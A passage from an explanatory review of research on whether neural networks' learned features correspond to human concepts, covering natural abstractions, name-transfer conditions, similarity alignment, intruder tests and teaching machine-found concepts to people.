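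The result does not require a particular kind of concept or a linear decoder, and it still covers some concepts when the classes are too alike to separate the rest. But pictures must lose no information about the concepts, the concepts must be independent of one another within each class, and the learned model must match the data exactly, which in practice requires unlimited data. The model must also use no more links between classes and concepts than really exist. Zheng and colleagues defend independence within a class with the example of wings and feathers, which are related in general but unrelated once we know that the animal is a bird. Independence looks harder to defend in other cases, such as sharks, where the sleeker ones may well be the better predators.

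### Whether different learners converge

A more ambitious reply is that the structure of the world leads different learners to some of the same concepts. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and a wide range of minds and machines converge on roughly the same summaries. For example, predicting how a gas will affect its surroundings usually requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. If the hypothesis is true, networks should often learn human concepts without labels.

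In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point to several signs that different learners converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks seem to contain representations of many human concepts. Engineers can also merge different networks or graft parts of one onto another, which suggests that the networks represent information in similar ways.

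This is good evidence that convergence happens, but weaker evidence that nature is the cause, because babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, and networks learn largely from texts and photographs that people made. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 research proposal, observes that a system trained on pictures with English captions needs English categories to predict the captions. The same discussion describes a test that avoids human data by using a random network of variables. In that test, the information linking two distant regions of 110 variables each had only about three to ten dimensions. This supports the idea of compact summaries, but the test can't show whether the summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

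Human cultures provide some evidence against the hypothesis. Traditional Polynesian navigators picture a third island, which may not exist, and track its position against the stars as they sail between two others. Some Western anthropologists mistook it for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. If people with the same brains can develop such different concepts for navigating the same ocean, a machine's concepts might differ far more.

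Defenders reply that learners may choose different concepts, but from a discrete set. On this view, someone who has never seen snow may lack the concept, but no two people have slightly different concepts of snow. Differences in what learners can observe are also compatible with the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. It concedes that the second system's lack of a concept of "blue" would probably not count against the hypothesis. But the mismatch would be just as inconvenient for someone who has to communicate with that system.

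The rotated squares pose a difficulty for the claim about gaps. The 45-degree angle was arbitrary, and 44 degrees would have worked as well, so a continuous range of codes connects the pair of features that people can name to the pair that mixes them. Picking out the right angle requires information beyond those pictures, which could be the fact that lamps change the brightness of things without changing their size.

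Wentworth and Lorell study a precise version of the general hypothesis, in which Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2, but may use different internal variables. Each person's variable must account for everything that connects the observations, so that once its value is known, X1 gives no further information about X2. They prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, exactly when X1 alone determines her variable and X2 alone does too. The condition is necessary because Bob might use X1 or X2 itself as his variable. It is sufficient because Bob's variable accounts for everything that connects the observations, so anything that each observation determines on its own can also be worked out from his variable. They call a variable that meets both requirements a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at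 equilibrium is a natural latent if X1 and X2 are the detailed states of two separate parts of the gas. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met, but many pairs of observations have no natural latent.

X1 and X2 are two photographs of the same square, each with the square in a random place. Either photograph reveals the square's size and brightness, and nothing else connects the photographs, so size and brightness together form a natural latent. The pair u1 and u2 is also a natural latent, because each pair determines the other. The theorem guarantees that Alice's information is somewhere in Bob's representation, but not that any single feature of Bob's corresponds to size. Someone still has to find the translation between the two representations.

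### True factors and human concepts

Even if a method recovered the true factors, one per feature, people might not think in terms of those factors. A program that draws coloured shapes may store each colour as amounts of red, green and blue. Three features that track these amounts would be perfectly disentangled, but someone who wants to know whether a shape is brown would have to work it out from all three. For this reason, Marconato and colleagues argue that disentanglement is not enough for interpretability. Recovering the factors up to order and scale also leaves the features unnamed. Someone has to find out which feature is brightness and whether a high value means bright or dark, and the name must keep its meaning when it passes from the person to the machine (name transfer).

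A feature that mixes two factors can also be a good concept. A photographer setting an exposure may care more about total light than about size or brightness separately, and would find a feature like u1 more useful. Unlabelled pictures contain no information about who will read the features.

The choice between the two codes hardly affects prediction. A rule that needs the size can use (u1 − u2)/√2 and get the same answer, and a later layer of the network can learn those weights just as easily. The choice matters when the system reports that u1 is high to someone who wants to know whether the square is large. If a rotation were the only uncertainty, two labelled pictures would be enough to identify both axes. A person would label the square at (1.41, 0) as large and bright and the one at (0, −1.41) as large and dim, with each property one standard deviation from its mean. Real encoders can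 bend a code as well as rotate it, and they mix many more factors, so they require more labels. The people who supply the labels also need to share the concepts of those who will use the system.

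## Matching a system's features to a person's concepts

Before using labels to choose between codes, people must decide what counts as a match between a feature and a concept. Marconato and colleagues propose a strict definition, under which a person must be able to apply a concept's name to a feature without changing the name's meaning. A looser approach from cognitive science checks whether a person and a machine treat the same things as similar, without comparing individual features.

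### The world, the machine and the person

The strict definition starts from a model with three sets of variables. G stands for the factors in the world that produce an input, M for the machine's features and H for the person's concepts. For a photograph of an apple, G includes the lighting, the camera angle and the chemistry of the apple's skin. M is the list of numbers the network computes from the photograph, and H is the set of concepts the person applies to it, such as "red" or "bruised". M and H both represent the same photograph, but neither has to represent it in terms of G.

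The map from H to M is the important link for understanding. It gives the features' values for each combination of the person's concepts. The map is usually partly random, because two photographs that a person would describe in the same words can produce different activations.

### Turning one knob

Name transfer means giving a system's feature the name of a person's concept. Suppose the person could change one concept, such as size, while holding the others fixed, and see which of the system's features change. If exactly one does, they can call that feature "size".

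For the squares from the last section, turning this knob changes only z1 in the original code. In the rotated code it changes both u1 and u2, so the person has no good reason to give the name to either.

A program that draws pictures can change one property at a time, so people can check which features respond. With photographs, people usually have to collect labelled examples and look for features that vary with the labels, which is less reliable. If most of the large squares in a collection are also bright, a feature that tracks only brightness will be higher for large squares, and people may mistake it for a feature that tracks size. Comparing two pictures that differ in size but not in brightness would expose the mistake, but a collection of photographs may contain no such pair.

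Marconato and colleagues turn this procedure into two conditions. Each feature Mⱼ that the person is supposed to understand must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(H_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π(j) picks out one concept for feature j, μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is independent noise.

- **D1:** While the concept H_π(j) stays fixed, Mⱼ does not change, even if someone forces the other concepts to change. In other words, each feature responds to one concept only.
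- **D2:** As the value of the concept goes up, the average of Mⱼ over the noise either always goes up or always goes down.

Several features may track the same concept, because a person can trace each of them back to it. For example, one feature may give a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. But every concept the system is supposed to convey needs at least one feature. Features that meet D1 also cannot have concept leakage, in which a feature named after one concept carries information about another.

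### Why one concept per feature is not enough

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, so the new part of their definition is D2. Suppose that squares come in sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that one feature codes these sizes as 0.7, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The feature depends only on size, so it satisfies D1. But as size increases, the feature's value falls, rises and falls again, so it fails D2. If the codes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the value rises at every step, and the feature satisfies both conditions.

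The shuffled code loses no information, and a person could decode it with a table of four entries. But the value for a square of size 2.5 could be anything in the shuffled code, whereas it should lie between 0.3 and 0.7 in the ordered code. Saying "the score went up because this feature was high" is also misleading with the shuffled code, since high values belong to sizes 1 and 3. D1 even permits a feature that gives sizes 1 and 3 the same value, in which case a person could not use any table to tell them apart.

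D2 applies to averages, so individual pictures may break the order. One picture of a size 1 square may give a value of 0.25 and one of a size 2 square 0.15, as long as the averages for the two sizes are 0.1 and 0.3. For a yes-or-no concept such as "has a tail", D2 requires only that the two averages differ.

Researchers can test both conditions by predicting each concept from the features with a straight-line formula and checking that each feature helps to predict only one concept. In the example, a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the ordered code and 2% of the variation in the shuffled one. But this test is too strict for curved relationships. Codes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 satisfy D2 perfectly, yet a straight line accounts for only 68% of their variation. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend measuring D1 and D2 separately.

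People also have to label fewer examples when a system's features match their concepts. If each concept has its own feature, changing each feature once is enough to find them all, so 20 yes-or-no concepts take about 20 examples. If the features mix the concepts arbitrarily, people may have to label an example of every combination, which for 20 concepts is 2²⁰, or just over a million.

### Groups of features and linked concepts

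A system can record the position of an object as a distance and an angle from the centre of the picture, while a person thinks in terms of left, right, up and down. Moving the object to the right changes both features, so neither satisfies D1. Still, many people could learn to read such a display. To allow for this, Marconato and colleagues define a block-wise version of their conditions, in which people transfer names to blocks of features instead of single features. Each block of features can respond to only one block of concepts. Within a block, the features can mix the concepts, provided the mixing is reversible and a person can anticipate how the features will change.

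The second proviso matters most. A rotation of the coordinates followed by rescaling should be easy to follow, but some reversible ways of bending a map of positions would confuse almost anyone. The concepts in a block also need to belong together. If "nose shape" and "sky colour" shared a block, changing someone's nose could alter the numbers for the sky. Marconato and colleagues consider this a psychological question and suggest settling it with user studies.

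Under this version of the definition, the rotated code for the squares might be acceptable, because size and brightness could form a block and a 45-degree rotation is reversible and fairly simple. But mathematics alone can't show whether people would find "large and bright" and "bright for its size" natural enough to use. The definition therefore gives clear answers about single features, while its answers about blocks depend on experiments that no one has run yet.

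Concepts can also affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so the features for temperature and colour should both change. D1 still holds because temperature affects the colour feature only by changing the metal's colour. Painting the metal should change the colour feature but not the temperature feature.

Even when two features each match a person's concept, they may not be linked in the system as they are in the person's thinking. Suppose an engineer asks what a steel bar would look like at 800 °C, and the system answers by raising its temperature feature. If nothing inside the system links temperature to colour, the colour feature doesn't change and the system describes a grey bar, though the engineer knows it would glow. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require that when people change a feature directly, the other features change as the person's corresponding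 concepts would.

### Hue, colour blindness and ripeness

Hue is among the most familiar concepts people have, but it does not fit D2. Hues form a circle that runs from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. A single feature that rises around the circle must drop suddenly somewhere, so two almost identical reds can get the highest and lowest values. Two features, the cosine and sine of the hue's angle, avoid this jump. If red is at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240, they give (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. Neither number is monotonic, and the first can't distinguish green from blue, but the pair identifies every hue. The block-wise version accepts such a pair if people can follow it, which seems likely for anyone who has used a colour wheel. D2 is therefore sufficient for a simple code, but too strict to be a general test of whether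 a person can understand one.

A colour-blind person who cannot tell red from green sees no difference when a feature that separates red apples from green ones changes, so they can't work out a name for the feature by watching it. They can still use the message "this apple is red" if they know that red apples of that variety are ripe, but they can't check the message for themselves. The model defines a person's concepts by what that person gets from the input, so it leaves out concepts that people know only from what others have told them.

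The biological processes that make an apple look ripe are part of G, but most people cannot name them. A network with one feature for each process might satisfy D1 and D2 with respect to G, but a feature for redness would be more useful to a shopper. However, redness is only a sign of ripeness, and some varieties are green when ripe. According to Marconato and colleagues, an apple sorter's explanations need to match only on the concepts and values that come up, so it doesn't matter how its colour feature responds to blue.

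### Whose concepts

Someone has to supply the labels that stand for H. Crowd workers can label everyday pictures but not tissue samples for a pathologist. Online databases and language models are cheaper, but they may leave out a concept the user needs or mix several meanings of a word. None of these sources is guaranteed to match a particular person's concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the system with a few from the user, perhaps by asking only about the concepts that match worst. How to find those concepts without a full set of labels is an open question.

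People differ in what they mean by even ordinary words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of how similar various concepts are and which features they have. They estimated that common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population. People tended to assume, wrongly, that others shared their meaning. Someone who sees a system's feature labelled with a familiar noun will probably also assume that the feature matches their own concept.

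Expertise adds to the differences between people's concepts. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate, describes the view that people's knowledge of words varies because they specialise in different kinds of work. It also argues that speakers can sometimes coordinate without agreeing on concepts. Marconato and colleagues likewise expect small differences in meaning to do little harm, and let the tolerable amount of mismatch depend on the application. This is reasonable for sorting apples, but riskier when two people act on the same word without noticing that they disagree about its meaning, because neither has a reason to ask what the other means.

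A single ordered feature can suit people who disagree about where to draw a line. Suppose one person calls squares of size 3 and above "large" and another starts at size 4. A yes-or-no feature called "large" can match only one of them, but an ordered feature called "size" suits both, since each can apply their own cut-off. If labellers disagree about what a word refers to, no single ordered feature will suit them all, and a system trained on their majority votes may not match any one person's vocabulary.

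### Matching similarity judgements

Psychologists can study people's concepts without asking them to name anything. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. Researchers can give a vision model the same task by comparing its representations of the three pictures. Representations of similar items, such as two sheep, lie close together (Google DeepMind, 2025). For each pair of pictures, the researchers multiply the two representations component by component and add up the products. The pair with the highest total counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

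A model with two features, "animal" and "green", might represent a dog as (2, 0), a leaf as (0, 2) and a lizard as (1, 2). The similarity of two items can be scored by multiplying their values for each feature and adding the products. The lizard and the leaf score 4, the lizard and the dog score 2, and the dog and the leaf score 0, so the dog is the odd one out. Most people would probably choose the leaf. Doubling the "animal" feature changes the dog to (4, 0) and the lizard to (2, 2). The lizard and the dog then score 8, while the lizard and the leaf still score 4, so the leaf becomes the odd one out.

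In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues made this kind of adjustment on a large scale. They used THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made among pictures of 1,854 objects. They learned a formula from these choices, x′ = Wx + b, that stretches, mixes and shifts the features of a large vision model so that the model's choices agree better with people's. The training target also reflected how uncertain people were about each choice. On THINGS, the model's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and variation among people limits the score to about 66.7%.

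The researchers then used the adjusted model as a teacher for other vision models. They had it sort the roughly 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, into 500 clusters. They drew ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how strongly the teacher favoured each answer. They then trained the other models to reproduce these preferences, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

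To test the result, they collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of sets, with five people seeing each set. The percentages below show how often a model agreed with the majority, and the last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Pictures in the set | Models before | Models after | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
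| All from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains came on sets from three different categories, where a choice depends on broad distinctions such as animal or plant. One ordinary image classifier had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of colour, texture or background, and the training moved them closer to other animals. The models' uncertainty also came to resemble people's. On these broad sets, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

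A model can score above the human figure without understanding human concepts better than people do. A majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so a model trained on average choices can be closer to the majority than most individuals are. The average also comes from a limited group, since participants in the new test were 18 to 50 years old and fluent in English, and the researchers excluded people with colour blindness.

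To measure how much of the gain came from human judgements, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also trained models on the preferences of a teacher that had not been adjusted to people, as reported in the study's preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). The ordinary classifier's agreement on THINGS rose from 34.9% to 47.5% with the unadjusted teacher and to 60.5% with the adjusted one, so about half of its gain did not depend on the human data. For DINOv2, a stronger model that had learned without labels, agreement fell slightly with the unadjusted teacher, from 51.2% to 49.5%, but rose to 62.1% with the adjusted one.

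The training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases where models had to learn new categories from one example each. The study measured agreement and accuracy, but did not test whether people could interpret the adjusted features or predict what the models would do.

### Agreement for different reasons

Similarity matching can miss what name transfer is used to find. Rotating all the axes together leaves every total in the task unchanged, so a model that represents squares by size and brightness makes the same odd-one-out choices as one that uses the rotated pair u1 and u2. Even perfect agreement with people on every set of three would therefore not show that any single feature has a name.

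Checking features one by one has the opposite weakness. In the lizard example, "animal" and "green" satisfied D1 and D2 both before and after the adjustment. A person could have named both features correctly and still been surprised by the choice of the dog, because the conditions do not cover how much weight the system gives each feature.

A fixed similarity score also ignores context. People may group a lizard with a leaf when the third picture is a fire engine, but with a dog when the third picture is a leaf. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for this, and that concepts may vary between individuals and cultures. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) finds, as its title indicates, that accounting for context brings models closer to people.

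Similarities do not supply names by themselves either. Researchers can try to pair up the items in two collections using only the distances within each, so that items far apart in one are also far apart in the other. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* and found correspondences between how people and large language models relate colours. The method works only if the pattern of distances is irregular enough. On a perfectly even colour wheel, turning every hue by 120 degrees would preserve all the distances and match red with green. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the method to people's visual judgements and verbal descriptions of materials, which agreed on broad categories but not item by item.

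Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They looked for a small set of dimensions that could predict the human choices from THINGS, and another that could predict 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier. They allowed no negative values and favoured dimensions on which most objects score zero. These restrictions rule out most rotations and tend to produce dimensions that people can label. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

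Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classed most of the human dimensions as semantic, meaning they concern what a thing is or is for. The network's dimensions were more often visual, such as "round" or "green", or a mixture of both. People and the network often picked the same odd one out, but in a sizable fraction of those cases they relied on very different dimensions. Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties. None of these networks had received Muttenthaler and colleagues' training, so the result does not show whether that training changes the reasons for a model's choices or only the choices.

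Labels based on a few examples can hide such differences. One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, and its highest-scoring pictures supported that name. Standard tools for explaining image models also suggested that the dimensions' labels were correct. But Mahner and colleagues compared this dimension with the human one for animals and found that the network's dimension gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Comparing photographs of a cage with and without its animal would have been a suitable test for this problem.

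## Whether people can learn the concepts a machine has found

People noticed the gap between "animals" and "cages" because they already had a concept of animals to compare with the network's dimension. A machine may also sort things into categories that people have no concept for. Researchers can then show people examples of a category and test whether they learn it.

### The intruder test

A topic model is a program that sorts a large collection of texts by subject without labels. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents, and assumed that the topics would make sense to a reader.

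To check this, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people to find the one that didn't belong. Most people readily pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire they can only guess, and a guess is right one time in six. A topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

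MP = (people who choose the intruder) / (people asked)

One topic from *New York Times* articles consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". When asked to pick the word that didn't belong, seven out of eight people chose "taxis", which the model had put in the topic, so the topic's score could be at most 1/8. In a related test, people saw the title and opening of a document with four topics and had to find the one that the model had not assigned to it. They found this easy for an encyclopedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but hard for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

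Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, was usually the best at predicting unseen text, but its topics scored worst when tested on people. Models that predicted better tended to have topics that made less sense. The test may partly explain this, because people had to spot a word that didn't belong to a topic, which is hard when the word comes from a closely related topic, even if both topics are sensible. Still, a good statistical fit did not guarantee topics that people could recognise.

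Researchers still use the test on newer systems. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied it to 56 features that sparse autoencoders had found in a small language model. The tester saw five snippets of text, four that activated a feature and one that did not, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The average score was 65%, rising to 78% for the snippets with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, so the scores are weak evidence of how non-experts would do. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the test on a model that predicts protein structure, where 61 of 141 features scored detectably better than guessing.

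An intruder test doesn't require anyone to put the category into words. Paulo and Belrose consider this an advantage, since they count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell intuitively which examples activate it, even if no short sentence describes what those examples have in common.

### Learning a group from ten examples

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, measured how well people learn a category from examples and, separately, from words. They studied two methods that learn from photographs without labels. SeLa learns features and sorts the photographs into groups at the same time. MoCo only learns features, so the researchers grouped the photographs afterwards with a standard clustering procedure. Each method produced 3,000 groups from the ImageNet collection.

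In each test, a crowd worker saw ten random pictures from one group and two new pictures, and chose the new picture that fitted the group better. Learnability is the probability of a correct choice:

Learnability(c) = P[h(S, x(z), x(1 − z)) = z]

Here S is the set of ten examples from group c, x(0) is a new picture from the group, and x(1) is a picture from outside it. A coin flip sets z to 0 or 1, which determines the order of the two new pictures, and h is the person's guess at z. For describability, a short description D replaces the ten examples:

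Describability(c, D) = P[h(D, x(z), x(1 − z)) = z]

Someone who guesses will score 50% on either measure.

Laina and colleagues arranged the groups by purity, which is 1 − H/log 1000, where H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the group and measures how mixed they are. A group whose pictures all have the same label has a purity of 1, one spread evenly over two labels has a purity of 0.9, and one spread evenly over 32 labels has a purity of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Each figure comes from ten groups, with 20 tests per group and three people per test.

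| Purity | SeLa, random alternative | SeLa, similar alternative | SeLa, description | MoCo, random alternative | MoCo, similar alternative | MoCo, description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 63.2 | 95.0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 | 96.5 | 62.5 | 96.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 64.7 | 96.3 |
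| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 63.5 | 98.0 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 64.3 | 97.8 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 |

When people had to choose between a picture from the group and a random one from outside it, they did nearly as well on most of these groups as on ImageNet's own categories, where they scored 99.0%. This includes groups with a purity between 0.5 and 0.6, which are as mixed as if their pictures were spread evenly over 16 to 32 labels. Networks that learn without labels can therefore form categories that don't match any ImageNet label but that people can learn from ten pictures.

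A random alternative makes the test easy, though. Suppose the ten examples show dogs on grass, and one new picture shows another dog on grass while the other shows a teapot. Anyone can choose correctly without knowing whether the group stands for dogs, for grass or for dogs on grass.

### Telling neighbouring groups apart

In a harder version of the test, Laina and colleagues took the alternative from the group whose average features were closest. Accuracy then ranged from 55.3% to 72.2% for SeLa and from 56.8% to 74.8% for MoCo. If people know the answer in a share k of the tests and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of a implies k = 2a − 1. By this calculation, people knew the answer in 98% of the tests on SeLa's purest groups when the alternative was random, but in only 44% when it came from the closest group. For SeLa's least pure groups, they knew the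 answer in 11% of the harder tests.

There may often have been little to learn. The methods made three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels, so they probably split many natural categories, and the lines between the resulting groups may be arbitrary. Laina and colleagues favour this explanation. But the network may also have picked up real differences that people can't see, or can't work out from ten examples. Some of the finer divisions were visible once someone looked for them. SeLa, for example, separated portraits of snow leopards from pictures of the whole animal, and beach volleyball from indoor volleyball.

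The test can't show which explanation is right for a given pair of groups. Researchers could first show people examples of both groups side by side, so that they know what contrast to look for. If people still did no better than chance, researchers could check whether a separately trained network makes the same distinction, which would be unlikely if the distinction were arbitrary.

A rough idea of each group is enough to browse a photo collection, but a doctor who treats two neighbouring groups of skin lesions differently has to tell them apart.

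### When words work better than examples

Descriptions were usually slightly less effective than examples. On ImageNet's own categories, accuracy was 95.6% when people saw only the name and 99.0% when they saw ten pictures, perhaps because some of the names were unfamiliar. SeLa's least pure groups were an exception, with accuracy of 84.2% for descriptions and 71.8% for examples. Many of these groups consisted of blurry or grainy photographs. Someone who looks at ten of them will probably search for a common subject, whereas the description "low quality photo" identifies what they share.

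People wrote these descriptions, but captions chosen by a program did almost as well, an early sign that features could be labelled automatically. The main results do not include tests against similar alternatives, so a score of 98.8% means that a description distinguishes a group from unrelated pictures, but it may not distinguish it from similar groups.

### Scoring groups without people

Tests with people are expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) puts the cost of one large study at $12,000, and *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) describes cost as a main obstacle to intruder tests on topic models. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) introduced reverse probing, which avoids this cost by using labels instead of participants.

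An ordinary probe is a simple formula that predicts a human label, such as "red", from a network's features. Reverse probing uses the labels to predict which group the network puts a picture in. Suppose a network places squares on the left and circles on the right, with red squares above blue ones but blue circles above red ones. No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour does no better than chance. But the pictures form four groups that can be predicted from colour and shape together, so the network has a group for "red square" without having a feature for "red".

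The score is the information that the labels Y give about the group K:

I(K; Y) = H(K) − H(K | Y)

H(K) is the uncertainty about the group before anyone sees the labels, and H(K | Y) is what remains afterwards. With four equally common groups, H(K) is 2 bits. The labels for colour and shape together remove all of it, so the score is 2 bits. The shape label alone leaves two possible groups, so the score is 1 bit.

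The researchers applied the method to many networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. Their own labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures and other properties came mostly from other trained classifiers. Some groups corresponded to a kind of object, while others depended on scenery, material or a combination of concepts. The networks that did best on standard recognition tests recovered more of ImageNet's categories and relied less on simple visual properties.

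Reverse probing is easy enough to use for ranking many networks, but it measures only how well a group can be predicted from concepts already on the list of labels. A category that people could learn from ten examples but have never named would score badly. A group could also score well because a formula with hundreds of weighted labels predicts it, even if nobody could keep the formula in mind.

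### Tests on later models

Vision models have become much more capable since SeLa and MoCo, which date from around 2020, but their features haven't reliably become easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested 84 units in each of nine models, with 30 people per unit, and reached the conclusion in its title. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 174 people in which a vision transformer was harder to interpret than two older networks.

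These studies also asked people to choose between two pictures, which can overstate how much they understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from an earlier test in which people saw pictures that activated a neuron strongly and others that barely activated it. The second set made it obvious that the neuron did not detect corn, so people could rule out the new picture of corn and choose correctly without knowing what the neuron did detect.

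*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. It presents the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), which classifies pictures using a small set of concepts. People label the final classes, such as "truck", but not the concepts. Training rewards concepts that help to rebuild the picture and predict its class, and encourages each concept to be clearly present in some pictures and absent from the rest. In one test, the model learned from handwritten digits labelled only "odd" or "even", and its ten concepts corresponded to the ten digits.

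De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM with an earlier system, BotCL, in a study of 72 people, mostly in their twenties and with varying expertise. Each person answered 18 questions, nine about each system. They had to find an intruder among five pictures, choose a picture to complete a set, or name what a set had in common. With LCBM's concepts, people were up to 25% more accurate at finding intruders and up to 64% more accurate at completing sets. They also gave more similar names to each LCBM concept.

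These are the largest differences, and the pictures came from sets of seven that activated each concept most strongly. In Paulo and Belrose's test, features were easier to recognise from such examples than from weaker ones, so people might find LCBM's concepts harder to recognise in everyday pictures. LCBM also attaches a list of 128 numbers to each concept. For a concept that people would call "vehicle", this list can include details of colour and size, which affect how much the concept counts towards each class. The classifier's use of these extra details is a form of concept leakage, and someone who has learned to recognise vehicles may still not know what information the classifier is using.

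### Choosing examples that people can learn from

The tests so far used random examples or those with the strongest activations, whereas a good teacher picks examples that help the student learn. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained one network to choose examples and another to learn from them. If the two networks train together, they can settle on an arbitrary code that works for them but that a person would not understand, such as using a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog".

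Milli and colleagues therefore trained the student first, on random examples of each concept, and then kept it fixed while the teacher learned which examples helped it most. Because the student has learned that examples of "dog" are dogs, the teacher can't use a giraffe. This is close to one round of a calculation that psychologists use to model human teaching, in which the teacher chooses examples e for a concept c with a probability that rises with the student's chance of inferring c from them:

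P(teacher chooses e for c) ∝ P(student infers c from e)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently the teacher chooses the best examples.

Suppose a teacher uses two pictures to show a student the concept "red", and pictures vary in size, colour, shape and whether they have a border. Two large red squares, one with a border and one without, also fit "large", "square", "large and red" and three other combinations. A student who finds all seven equally likely has a 1 in 7 chance of being right. A large red square without a border and a small red circle with one share only their colour, so the student can be certain. After training in two steps, the teacher network chose pairs that shared only the properties defining the concept 87% of the time. Random pairs did so 36% of the time, and pairs from a teacher trained jointly with its student never did.

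People benefited much less than the student network. In a test of the picture concepts, 40 people who saw the teacher's examples classified 76% of new pictures correctly, while 40 others who saw random examples classified 71% correctly. Guessing would give 50%. In a harder task, each concept consisted of lines close to one of two lengths, and people were counted as correct only if they rated five test lines correctly. Accuracy was 18% with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones.

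The people's expectations seem to have differed from the student network's. Many apparently assumed that a concept has one typical length, so after seeing a short line and a long one, they thought a medium line belonged too. In the picture task, they paid too much attention to colour. Examples that are ideal for one learner can therefore mislead another with different assumptions. Milli and colleagues did not test people on examples from the jointly trained teacher or a human teacher, so the experiment shows only that the network's choices were better than random ones.

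### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In these experiments, people learned categories that were either simple or close to ones they already had. It is harder to show that people can learn a concept that only a machine has found. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its representations nevertheless contained many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

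To find candidates, the researchers collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred sequence of moves and weaker alternatives. The researchers looked for a direction v in the activations, with as few non-zero components as possible, such that

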